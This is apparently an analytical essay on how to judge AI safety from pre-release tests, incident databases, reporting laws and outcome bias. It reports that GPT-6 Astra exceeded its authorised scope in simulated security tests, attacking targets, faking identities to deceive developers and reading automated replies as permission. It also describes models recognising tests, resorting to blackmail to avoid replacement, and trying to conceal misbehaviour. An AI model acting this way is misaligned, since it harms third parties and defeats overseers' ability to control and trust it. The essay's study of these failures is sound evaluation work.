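The pharmacy chain from the earlier example could use a safety case for its chatbot. The objective might be that wrong answers send no more than one customer in a million to hospital each year. The developer argues that the model rarely gives dangerous answers and that pharmacists catch most of those it gives. Its evidence is the 1,000 test questions and the records of a trial. The scope is limited to adult customers using the current model, with a pharmacist checking the answers.

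Suppose the chain stops the checks to save money. The developer's argument depended on the pharmacists, so nobody has shown that the chatbot is safe in its new use. This doesn't prove that the chatbot is dangerous, but safety cases start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, so the verdict goes back to "unsafe". The chain must restore the checks, or somebody must write a new case that doesn't rely on them.

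Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers update a case after release, at regular intervals or when something undermines it, such as the discovery of a new way around the safeguards or a decision to give more people access. If the case relies on a filter that blocks a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should track the share it actually blocks. The developer may also have to explain how it will prevent the uses it has excluded, since people may not read the exclusions.

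A safety case differs from an ordinary checklist because its conclusion has to be about outcomes. The developer has to show that it followed its safety framework and explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. So a safety case is about harm, even though people judge it before any harm occurs. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use one after harm occurs, to assess whether a developer was negligent.

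Critics of safety cases in other industries say these cases create false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

Scope is even harder to set for general-purpose models, because millions of people use them for almost anything and no developer can assess every way they might cause harm. A narrower scope is easier to defend, but if a developer writes a safety case only for office work and sells the model to everyone, the case does not cover most of its customers.

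### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it in simulations where it could attack software outside the scope of a security test. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust and install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

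Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who accepted the reply as permission would have recorded fewer violations.

The 29.2% figure does not estimate how often the public version of Astra attacks anyone, because AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour, and most customers never ask a model to run a security test. No real systems were at risk, and a model might behave differently if they were.

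The result still matters for the public product because it shows that Astra's training alone doesn't reliably keep it within its authorised scope, so the public depends heavily on OpenAI's safeguards. AISI thinks isolation and monitoring may be needed as well, and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

OpenAI had tested for the same kind of failure and got the opposite ranking. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether models exceed their authorisation when a task is hard or impossible. OpenAI reported that, without the safeguards used in its products, Sol went beyond the authorised targets in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. The table also covers the internal coding tasks from OpenAI's simulation.

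| Test | What the evaluator counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hard or impossible tasks | Going beyond the authorised targets | 0% | 48% |
| OpenAI, simulated internal coding tasks | Flags for more serious misbehaviour | 34 | 73 |
| AISI, simulated security tests | Completed supply-chain attacks | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Astra appeared to respect limits much better than Sol in OpenAI's evaluation, but the reverse appeared true in AISI's. Both results could be correct, because the two organisations gave the models different tasks and counted different things. A model that has learned to give up on an impossible task may still attack a target that appears reachable.

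If the criterion is that a model should reliably stay within its scope, AISI's result should carry more weight, because a single clear set of violations refutes a claim of reliability, while a test without violations can't prove it. A model that breaks the rules 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a violation, but would break them about 1,000 times over 100,000 real tasks of the same kind. Another reason to give AISI's result more weight is that AISI doesn't sell the model. Socket makes the more general point that OpenAI's findings show better behaviour in the tested settings, but not in every environment.

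### People whom the tests leave out

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers evaluate general-purpose AI as if every user were a typical adult. Internal test teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for failures they can imagine encountering themselves. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may seem like a friendly conversation to a child.

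They support this with examples of harm from 2017 to 2026, sorted by the age of the people affected. In 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. An eating-disorder chatbot gave harmful weight-loss advice. Older people have lost money to criminals who used AI to clone voices, and a lawsuit alleges that an insurer used an algorithm to deny care to older patients.

Williams and Scurrell then propose five factors that affect how easily a system's behaviour turns into injury. They include how well people understand what the system is and where it fails, how easily they can stop using it, and how much damage they can do by acting on a wrong answer. Four of the five raise the risk for people over 65, more than for any other age group. Yet most rules that adapt technology to the user's age protect only children.

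An overall average can hide a high rate of dangerous answers in one group. Suppose 50 of the pharmacy's 1,000 test questions concern children's doses, and all three dangerous answers are among them. The model passes with an overall rate of 0.3%, but its rate for children is 6%, twelve times the permitted limit. If the test had included no questions about children, it would not have revealed this problem.

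The evidence for the wider claim is weaker. Williams and Scurrell rely mainly on incidents rather than a review of companies' tests, so they don't establish how many evaluations assume a typical adult. Some of their cases also have little to do with who the user is. An elderly patient whose insurer denies care with an algorithm may never touch the system, and a finance employee who sent $25 million to fraudsters after a deepfake video call was a working adult. They also say that nobody has fully validated their five factors, and that the incident record overrepresents severe cases from large organisations in rich Western countries.

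Their remedy doesn't depend on all of this being right. They would have outside evaluators list the main risks for each age group and report what proportion have a test, a baseline and a level that triggers action. Child psychologists and specialists in ageing would join the test teams. Some harms, such as emotional dependence, build up over months, so evaluators would also have to follow users after release. A pharmacy could start more simply by separately reporting the rates of dangerous answers for children and for older customers.

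### Whether a test predicts conduct in use

Even a test that covers the right users and harms may fail to predict how a model behaves later, because the model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models to take fewer covert actions. The models often reasoned about being in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert behaviour less common. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

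In 2026, evaluators repeatedly found signs that AI systems were aware of their test environments. In April AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and took precautions to hide its location. The agent still worked out that it was running at AISI, identified one of its human operators and determined when the institute had done some of its research. In June METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results, and OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests.

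A model that recognises it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or it may attack more freely because it has worked out that the targets aren't real. AISI's 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to what an unprotected Astra would do outside a simulation. AISI concludes only that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" there.

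Good results can be hard to interpret. METR says it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models might have learned to hide them. The same result would look like progress under a simple pass mark.

Anthropic researchers built a test in which a model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and they closed off other options until the harmful one looked best. Critics can also reasonably ask what such a contrived scenario has to do with ordinary use. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, one of the researchers, Lynch, replies that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger says they had made it very clear that the test didn't represent normal use. Their defence works if the claim is that the model can resort to blackmail under pressure, but it doesn't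 show how often customers will meet such behaviour.

The test questions may also have been in a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version and found two previously unknown flaws, so memorization can't explain all of its skill.

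A bad result is generally more informative than a good one. A model that breaks into a network once has the ability to do so, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools. The main exceptions are cheating and mistakes in the set-up, so evaluators need to read through what the model did rather than rely on the final score.

### Tests with stated limits

Narrow tests are still useful. Every test has limits, and readers can allow for them if the evaluator states them clearly. For Zero Energy, AISI reported that the safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network and that the models had started with too much access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test models from both outside and inside the network in the next version.

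Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he urged organisations to improve their defences despite the evaluation's limits.

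The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. AISI was measuring what the model can do, not what OpenAI lets customers do with it, so the response doesn't contradict AISI. To judge the product, someone would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on and try to get past them.

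An evaluation's stated limits help only if decision-makers see them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* takes its headline from the fastest run, which cost about $50. The article also gives the median of about 15 hours and $168, but a company that buys the model may see only the headline.

A developer that states an evaluation's limits before release also has less room to reinterpret the results later. If it has written that it didn't test the model with children, it can't cite a good score in its defense when a child gets hurt, or claim that it didn't know about the gap.

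## How realised harm is counted

When a child gets hurt after following a chatbot's advice, the injury counts against the developer only if someone notices it, links it to the AI system, reports it and classifies it. Injuries can go uncounted at each of these steps, and more go uncounted for some developers than for others. Comparing developers also requires knowing how much people use each system.

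### From an injury to a record

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot harms 100 customers in a year. Sixty realise that the medicine made them ill, while the other forty blame the illness they were treating. Twenty of the sixty suspect the chatbot, five of those complain, and the pharmacy tells the developer about two. In this invented example, the developer has harmed 100 people but has a record of two injuries. Another developer could harm 20 people and have a record of 15 because the pharmacy chain using its chatbot phones every customer a week later.

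The link between a harm and AI is often hard to establish. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten cases through a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They also discarded a school shooting by a user whose violent conversations OpenAI had flagged but allegedly not passed on to the authorities. They reasoned that OpenAI's systems might have helped to detect the attack but didn't cause it.

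The Future of Life Institute lists what appears to be the same shooting, in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, among OpenAI's safety incidents. The event therefore counts against OpenAI on only one of the two lists, though neither choice is absurd.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, includes alleged harms as well as confirmed ones. It can therefore record cases that would take years to prove, but some of the allegations may be false.

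The people who classify harm also decide how many incidents it counts as. In early 2026, xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, according to researchers cited by the Future of Life Institute. Gomez and colleagues match Grok's non-consensual images of people to a single entry in the AI Incident Database. Ranking developers by number of entries would give those images the same weight as one bad answer from a chatbot.

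Severity scales only partly solve this. Gomez and colleagues think a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and the whole collection 4 or 5. But when they applied numerical descriptions of each level, the images didn't reach Level 4 in any one category of harm. They scored Level 3 in several categories at once, and the scale can't add these up. Gomez and colleagues nonetheless report that the images passed their severity test, which requires Level 4, so they must have relied on their own judgement as well as on the scale.

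Even a complete list of injuries has to be compared with how many people use the system, because ten injuries among a thousand users is a far higher rate than ten among a hundred million. An incident database only counts events, and the developers hold most of the data on use.

### Outsiders find most recorded incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that companies had followed laws and standards on what to do after releasing an AI system. They began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept the relevant incidents from 2020 to 2026. They then removed malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes, which left 480 incidents.

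A program searched the reports for words suggesting that a company had taken actions such as monitoring its system, telling the authorities or withdrawing the product. Mumtaz and colleagues matched the results to nine provisions. Two come from the EU's AI Act, two from its data protection law, the GDPR, and five from a voluntary framework by the US standards agency NIST.

| What the program looked for | Result |
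|---|---|
| Monitoring after release (AI Act) | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| A report of a serious incident (AI Act) | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents it applied to |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system (NIST) | Evidence in 57.5% of incidents |
| Data protection duties (GDPR) | Too little evidence to judge in 92.2% of 219 incidents |
| Discovery through internal monitoring | 24 of 480 incidents, or 5% |

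The 77.1% figure is not a rate of lawbreaking. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so nobody could have broken it in 2020, and its monitoring duty covers only high-risk systems. A reporter covering an injury also has little reason to describe the company's monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues say their method doesn't replace a legal assessment, and they leave comparing the program's answers with those of experts to future research.

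The paper also reports that 99.6% of incidents show no evidence of a data protection impact assessment. Article 35 of the GDPR requires these assessments, but it isn't among the nine provisions the paper lists, so it's unclear how the program checked for the assessments.

The paper rates 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies found themselves as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders found. But the program used the way an incident came to light as part of its evidence for monitoring, so an incident that a company's own monitoring had caught was likely to score well for that reason alone.

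Mumtaz and colleagues mention two other problems. Companies that monitor their systems may be better run in general. The database also probably misses incidents that companies discover and fix in private, so the 5% figure doesn't measure the share of all incidents that companies discover. The figure does show that nearly all of this public record comes from journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits, so a developer that attracts little attention will tend to look safer than it is.

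### What developers must report

A legal duty to report could fill some of these gaps, since developers see things that journalists don't. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates such a duty for developers of the most powerful models, and the EU's AI Act creates one for providers of high-risk AI systems.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| One death or injury | Counts if it results from access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control | Death or serious harm to health counts |
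| Damage to property | More than $1 billion in a single incident of certain kinds | Serious damage counts |
| Breach of fundamental rights | Not covered | Counts |
| No harm yet | Counts if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Mostly doesn't count |

Gomez and colleagues find that under both laws, developers usually have to report only after harm has occurred. They read all four of the AI Act's categories of serious incident as requiring harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. For example, a recruitment system could break discrimination law without injuring anyone.

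The text of SB 53 supports this but is narrower than Gomez and colleagues describe. They say that the theft of a model's weights counts if it leads to death, injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the law's section on whistleblowers. Under the reporting duty, the theft counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer whose most dangerous model was stolen would have no critical safety incident to report until somebody was hurt.

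The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies only to SB 53's category for catastrophic harm. That category is also limited to certain kinds of conduct, such as expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. If 60 customers died because the pharmacy's chatbot recommended wrong doses, this would probably not be a critical safety incident in California. In the EU, one customer going to hospital could be enough if the chatbot counted as a high-risk system.

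SB 53 imposes another duty that applies even if no harm has occurred. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it doesn't provide a warning before one occurs.

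The deception trigger also depends on the developer's judgement. A developer must report an event such as GPT-5.6 Sol's attempt to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour only if the event demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

### When to report before anyone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues propose that reporting before harm occurs is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm.

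Someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon could meet all three. The developer can read the conversation but can't see what the user does in a laboratory, while a hospital may see the victims without knowing about the conversation. A developer that waits for confirmed harm may never learn that any occurred, or may learn too late to help.

The second condition would be hard to apply case by case, because a developer can't easily estimate what an anonymous user will do. Gomez and colleagues therefore turn it into a short list. A developer would report any help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, any theft of model weights and any loss of control, whether or not harm had followed. They take the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a case of smallpox however few people are ill.

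A fixed list is easier to follow, but it will produce false alarms. A doctor can identify smallpox with a laboratory test, but "assistance" with a weapon could mean anything from a complete protocol to a chemistry lesson. The ten cases are little help in estimating how many false alarms to expect, because Gomez and colleagues chose notable incidents rather than a sample of ordinary conversations. Applying their rules, they escalated five of the ten, put two on a lower level of alert and discarded three. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently.

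The case for mandatory reporting holds even if the list isn't exactly right, because developers have most of the early evidence of danger and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, the least incentive to report it.

### Who can see the reports

Reports under SB 53 will do little to improve the public record. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain them through records requests, and lawmakers may receive versions with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary, but the California Legislature requires it to be anonymised and aggregated, so a reader could learn how many incidents the office had reviewed but not which developer had the most.

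There are some reasons for secrecy. A detailed report of how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat it, and developers may write more candidly if competitors won't read their reports. But the state could name the developer and the general type of incident without publishing the method.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it's also unclear what happens after a developer files a report. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 sets a fine for large developers that fail to report an incident, but the penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers of equally powerful models, which have the same duty to report.

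### Harm without a single incident

Some harm has no clear beginning and no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

That alarming number doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would have these problems even if they had never used a chatbot, and some may turn to ChatGPT because they already feel unwell. To count the harm, researchers would need to know how many similar people develop the same problems without using ChatGPT. Counting none of these users as harmed would be as misleading as counting them all, because even a small increase in risk could harm many people in a group this large.

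Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act handles harm from many small incidents well. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the damage from "a single incident" and has no provision for adding up smaller ones. European financial rules do better because they require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause. They also set several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a cost above €100,000, so a failure doesn't have to be catastrophic to count.

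Gomez and colleagues propose that developers continuously monitor such conditions. The industry would first agree on categories, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping problems under different names. Developers would then track how common each problem is and report a sudden spike, a sustained rise or a rate above a set limit. Banks already handle fraud losses in a similar way.

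Tracking a product's harm over time would help to detect a model update that makes things worse, but it wouldn't show whether the starting level was acceptable. If a chatbot has harmed the same number of people every month since its release, a developer that sets its own baseline can treat that number as normal. An outside body should therefore set at least some of the limits by comparing harm among users with harm among people who don't use the product.

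### What a clean record proves

A developer will often have no events to count for the rarest and worst harms. A record with no events is stronger evidence of safety if it covers a longer period and more systems.

Suppose an event has probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting through *n* trials without an event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

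(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This 95% upper bound is often called the rule of three. If the true probability were higher, a record with no harm would occur less than 5% of the time.

In the original pharmacy example, the model that failed its test injured someone about once in 5,000 questions. If its trial of 1,000 questions causes no injuries, the upper bound on its injury rate is 3 in 1,000, which is 15 times the true rate. The pharmacy would need about 15,000 questions without an injury to rule out a rate as high as 1 in 5,000, and this model would probably injure someone before then.

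To show that a yearly rate is below 1 in 10,000, someone would need about 30,000 system-years without an event. That could mean 30,000 independent systems running for one year, or 1,000 running for thirty. The illustrative safety case described earlier aimed for a yearly probability of catastrophe below one in ten million, which would take 30 million system-years. At the other extreme, one clean year of a single system shows only that the yearly probability is below 95%. (The shortcut fails when *n* is that small, so this figure comes from the full equation.)

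Unnoticed harm weakens the evidence further. If people detect and report only one injury in ten, no reported injuries in *n* trials gives an upper bound on the injury rate of about 30/*n* instead of 3/*n*. The pharmacy would then need ten times as many questions to draw the same conclusion.

A few injuries don't establish much about which developer is safer. Suppose two equally safe models answer the same number of questions, and three customers get hurt. The chance that all three used the same model is 25%. With six injuries, the chance that all six used the same model is about 3%. An outsider who calls one developer dangerous because it had three injuries and the other had none could easily be punishing bad luck, although the details of each case may still reveal carelessness.

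### Why AI deployments aren't independent trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but copies of the same AI model don't fail independently. If someone finds a prompt that gets past one copy's safeguards, it will probably work on the others. The safeguards at a thousand pharmacies that use the same model can therefore all fail in the same week.

Suppose 10,000 pharmacies use the chatbot for three years without a serious accident. If accidents at different pharmacies are independent, this gives 30,000 system-years, enough to show a yearly rate below 1 in 10,000. If the main danger is instead a bad update that reaches every pharmacy at once, the number of updates matters more than the number of pharmacies. With twelve updates in those three years, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one causes an accident is about 22%.

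The probability also changes from one trial to the next. A developer may update the model or connect it to new tools, customers may start to trust it with harder questions, and attackers learn over time. A record from when few criminals knew about a product is weak evidence of how safe it will be once thousands of them try to exploit it.

A clean record is still good evidence about frequent failures that affect customers separately, such as an occasional wrong dose. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures shared by every copy of a system, which include many of the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

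### The comparison with driverless cars

Driverless cars show what is needed to count harm well. Their operators know how many miles the cars have driven, crashes are usually obvious, and US regulators require companies to report them. Governments have also recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, which provides a comparison.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, made this comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They found that, per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

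Waymo employees wrote the study, though outsiders can check much of the crash data. The comparison requires an estimate of how many crashes human drivers never report. The study covers a few American cities through January 2025, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform on snowy country roads or after a major update to the software they share. Copies of a chatbot share a model in much the same way.

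Even 56.7 million miles are too few to show that a fleet's death rate is below the American average, which is a little over one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its rate is below one per 100 million. Driving 56.7 million miles without one would show only that the rate is below about five per 100 million.

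General-purpose chatbots have no unit of use equivalent to the mile. A developer can count conversations, but a request for a poem carries almost no risk, while a question about mixing medicines could be dangerous. Chatbots also have no obvious human rate of harm to be compared with, because no profession does everything that people ask of ChatGPT.

A narrower product is easier to judge. The pharmacy chain could count questions about medicines, follow up a random sample of customers, and compare the number of injuries per 100,000 questions with the same rate when human staff give the advice. This would show whether replacing its staff with the chatbot puts customers at greater risk, but not how safe the underlying model is for other purposes.

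### Grades for nine companies

The AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to compare developers across all their products. The table shows each company's overall grade in the Summer 2026 edition next to its grade for "Current Harms". It also includes the results of two of the four benchmark collections that the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers for that domain.

| Company | Overall grade | Current Harms grade | TrustLLM (higher is better) | Center for AI Safety average (lower is better) |
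|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | Not available | Not available |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| xAI | F | F | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.50 | 69.3 |

TrustLLM combines tests of truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. The Center for AI Safety's average includes tests of whether a model lies under pressure, whether it refuses dangerous questions about viruses, how it behaves in text-based adventure games, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy on academic questions. These tests may be useful, but they don't measure realised harm, since a model that deceives a character in a game hasn't harmed anyone.

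Real events seem to have influenced the grades. xAI matched Google DeepMind on TrustLLM and beat it on the Center for AI Safety's average, yet it received an F for Current Harms while Google DeepMind received a C. Reviewers criticised xAI for Grok's mass production of sexual images, including images of children. Reviewers choose their own weights, so they could give this record far more than an equal share. That freedom makes the grade more sensitive to harm, but readers can't tell how much of it reflects harm rather than test scores.

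The incident indicator covers events with "serious potential or actual harm", so its entries vary considerably. Those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind include deaths that families blame on chatbots in lawsuits, where the companies dispute responsibility or settled without resolving it. Alibaba's entry concerns an AI agent that mined cryptocurrency during training until a firewall detected it, which is closer to a near miss. DeepSeek and Mistral have entries for cyberattacks against them.

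The Institute doesn't adjust these events for how much each company's products are used. OpenAI has far more users than Mistral, so it would probably face more lawsuits even if both companies' products were equally dangerous per conversation. A company can also lengthen its own record by being open about incidents. The entry about Chinese state-sponsored hackers misusing Claude exists largely because Anthropic detected the campaign and published a report on it. Reviewers may give Anthropic credit for this, but anyone who simply counted entries would penalise it.

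The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the index doesn't include the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. The Institute also names psychosis, the loss of independent thinking and effects on education among the harms that benchmarks miss.

The Institute could make the incident record more useful without waiting for new laws. It could separate proven harm from allegations and near misses, and list attacks on a company apart from harm caused by its products. It already sends the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered this time. It could use the next survey to ask how many people use each product, how many complaints of injury the company received and how it looks for injuries that nobody complains about.

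## How luck and hindsight distort judgement by results

Even a perfect count of injuries wouldn't show how careful each developer had been, because two equally careless developers can have different luck. Suppose two companies each fail to test their chatbot's answers about children's medicines. The first chatbot recommends the wrong dose to a father, who gives it to his child, and the child dies. The second chatbot recommends the same wrong dose to another father, but he has run out of the medicine. Most people would blame the first company far more, although both companies made the same decision and neither controlled whether the father had the medicine.

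### Moral luck

Philosophers call this problem moral luck, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1976. Nagel's *Moral Luck*, which began as a reply to Williams, describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. The driver will blame himself for a death if a child runs into the road and the truck can't stop in time, but will blame himself only slightly for the brakes if no child appears. He is equally negligent either way, and he can't control whether a child runs into the road.

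The case for blaming both drivers equally starts from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004, revised 2025) calls the Control Principle. Under this principle, we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. People already accept this in simple cases. If a woman steps on your toes and you learn that somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her.

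The philosopher David Enoch gives the example of a basketball coach choosing who takes the last shot of a tied game. He argues that we can judge her choice by the odds she knew, whether or not the ball goes in. He also thinks the quality of her choice predicts her later choices better than the result of that one shot does. This matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a developer's next release.

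On the other side, Michael Moore points out that we resent people more when they cause harm than when they only risk it, and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Nagel argues that the Control Principle, applied consistently, would leave almost nothing to blame anyone for, because luck also shapes people's characters and the situations they face. He also denies that the harsher verdict is just a passing reaction to bad news. Someone who has left a baby in a bath with the water running knows, as he rushes up the stairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't.

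Experiments by Kneer and Machery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, weaken Moore's argument. When participants compared two stories that differed only in the outcome, they tended to blame both people equally. When each participant read only one story, those who read the harmful version assigned more blame, almost entirely because they thought the person had been more negligent. So people may blame the unlucky driver more because they wrongly infer that he took less care. This doesn't settle the philosophical question, but anyone who judges a single developer after a single accident could make the same mistake.

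Michael Zimmerman argues that the driver who hits the child is responsible for more than the other driver, because he is responsible for a death, but isn't more blameworthy. Williams similarly thought that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel a special regret that bystanders don't, and may want to compensate the family. On this approach, the first company may owe the child's family something that the second company owes nobody, but an auditor should give both companies the same grade for care.

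### Outcome bias

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people can judge a decision separately from its result. In the first of five experiments, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 medical decisions and rated the thinking behind each from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the average rating by 0.70 points.

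Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, but those seven still showed outcome bias.

In another experiment, Baron and Hershey measured trust instead of ratings. They asked 111 members of a class on decision-making to imagine that another student was choosing decks of cards for both of them. Each would get $20 when the student drew a red card. One deck was ordinary, and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. The other student used each deck once and either won both times or lost both times. After two wins, 18 participants became more willing to let the student choose again and one became less willing. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing.

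Some of the losers had chosen better than the winners. A student who draws a black card from the unknown deck has a reason to switch to the ordinary one, while a student who draws a red card has a reason to stay. In the version that began with the unknown deck, both students switched, so the loser, who had drawn black, made the better second choice but still lost the participants' trust.

The first experiment had only twenty students, and each saw both versions of a case, so some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated its heart cases online with 692 participants, each of whom read only one version. This is closer to real life, where nobody sees the same decision turn out both ways. Using an analysis plan published beforehand, they found an effect of between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations,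 compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even participants who said the outcome shouldn't count showed an effect of 0.64.

Judgements of OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra are open to the same bias. The decision will probably look prudent if nobody gets past the model's filters, and it will look reckless if a criminal does. Neither result will change what OpenAI knew at release, so it would help if critics and defenders recorded their verdicts now.

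### Hindsight bias

Baron and Hershey told their participants the exact risk. In real disputes people usually have to estimate it, so they can make a second error. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* explains that hindsight bias makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, while outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused it was careless. People judging an AI developer can make both errors at once.

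Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, had 76 Stanford undergraduates judge the same precaution before or after a flood. A city had built a drawbridge and could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch it in winter. Without an operator, ice or a loose boat might get stuck under the bridge and flood the area, causing about $1 million in damage. The operator was worth the money only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

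The students watched a slide show with about 30 minutes of recorded testimony. One group saw a planning hearing, held before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The second saw a trial, held after the city had decided not to hire one and a flood had damaged a bakery. The third saw the same trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and told them to think of other ways events could have turned out.

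| What the students saw | Thought the city should hire an operator, or was liable for not doing so |
|---|---|
| Hearing before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial after the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial after the flood, with the warning | 14 of 25 (56%) |

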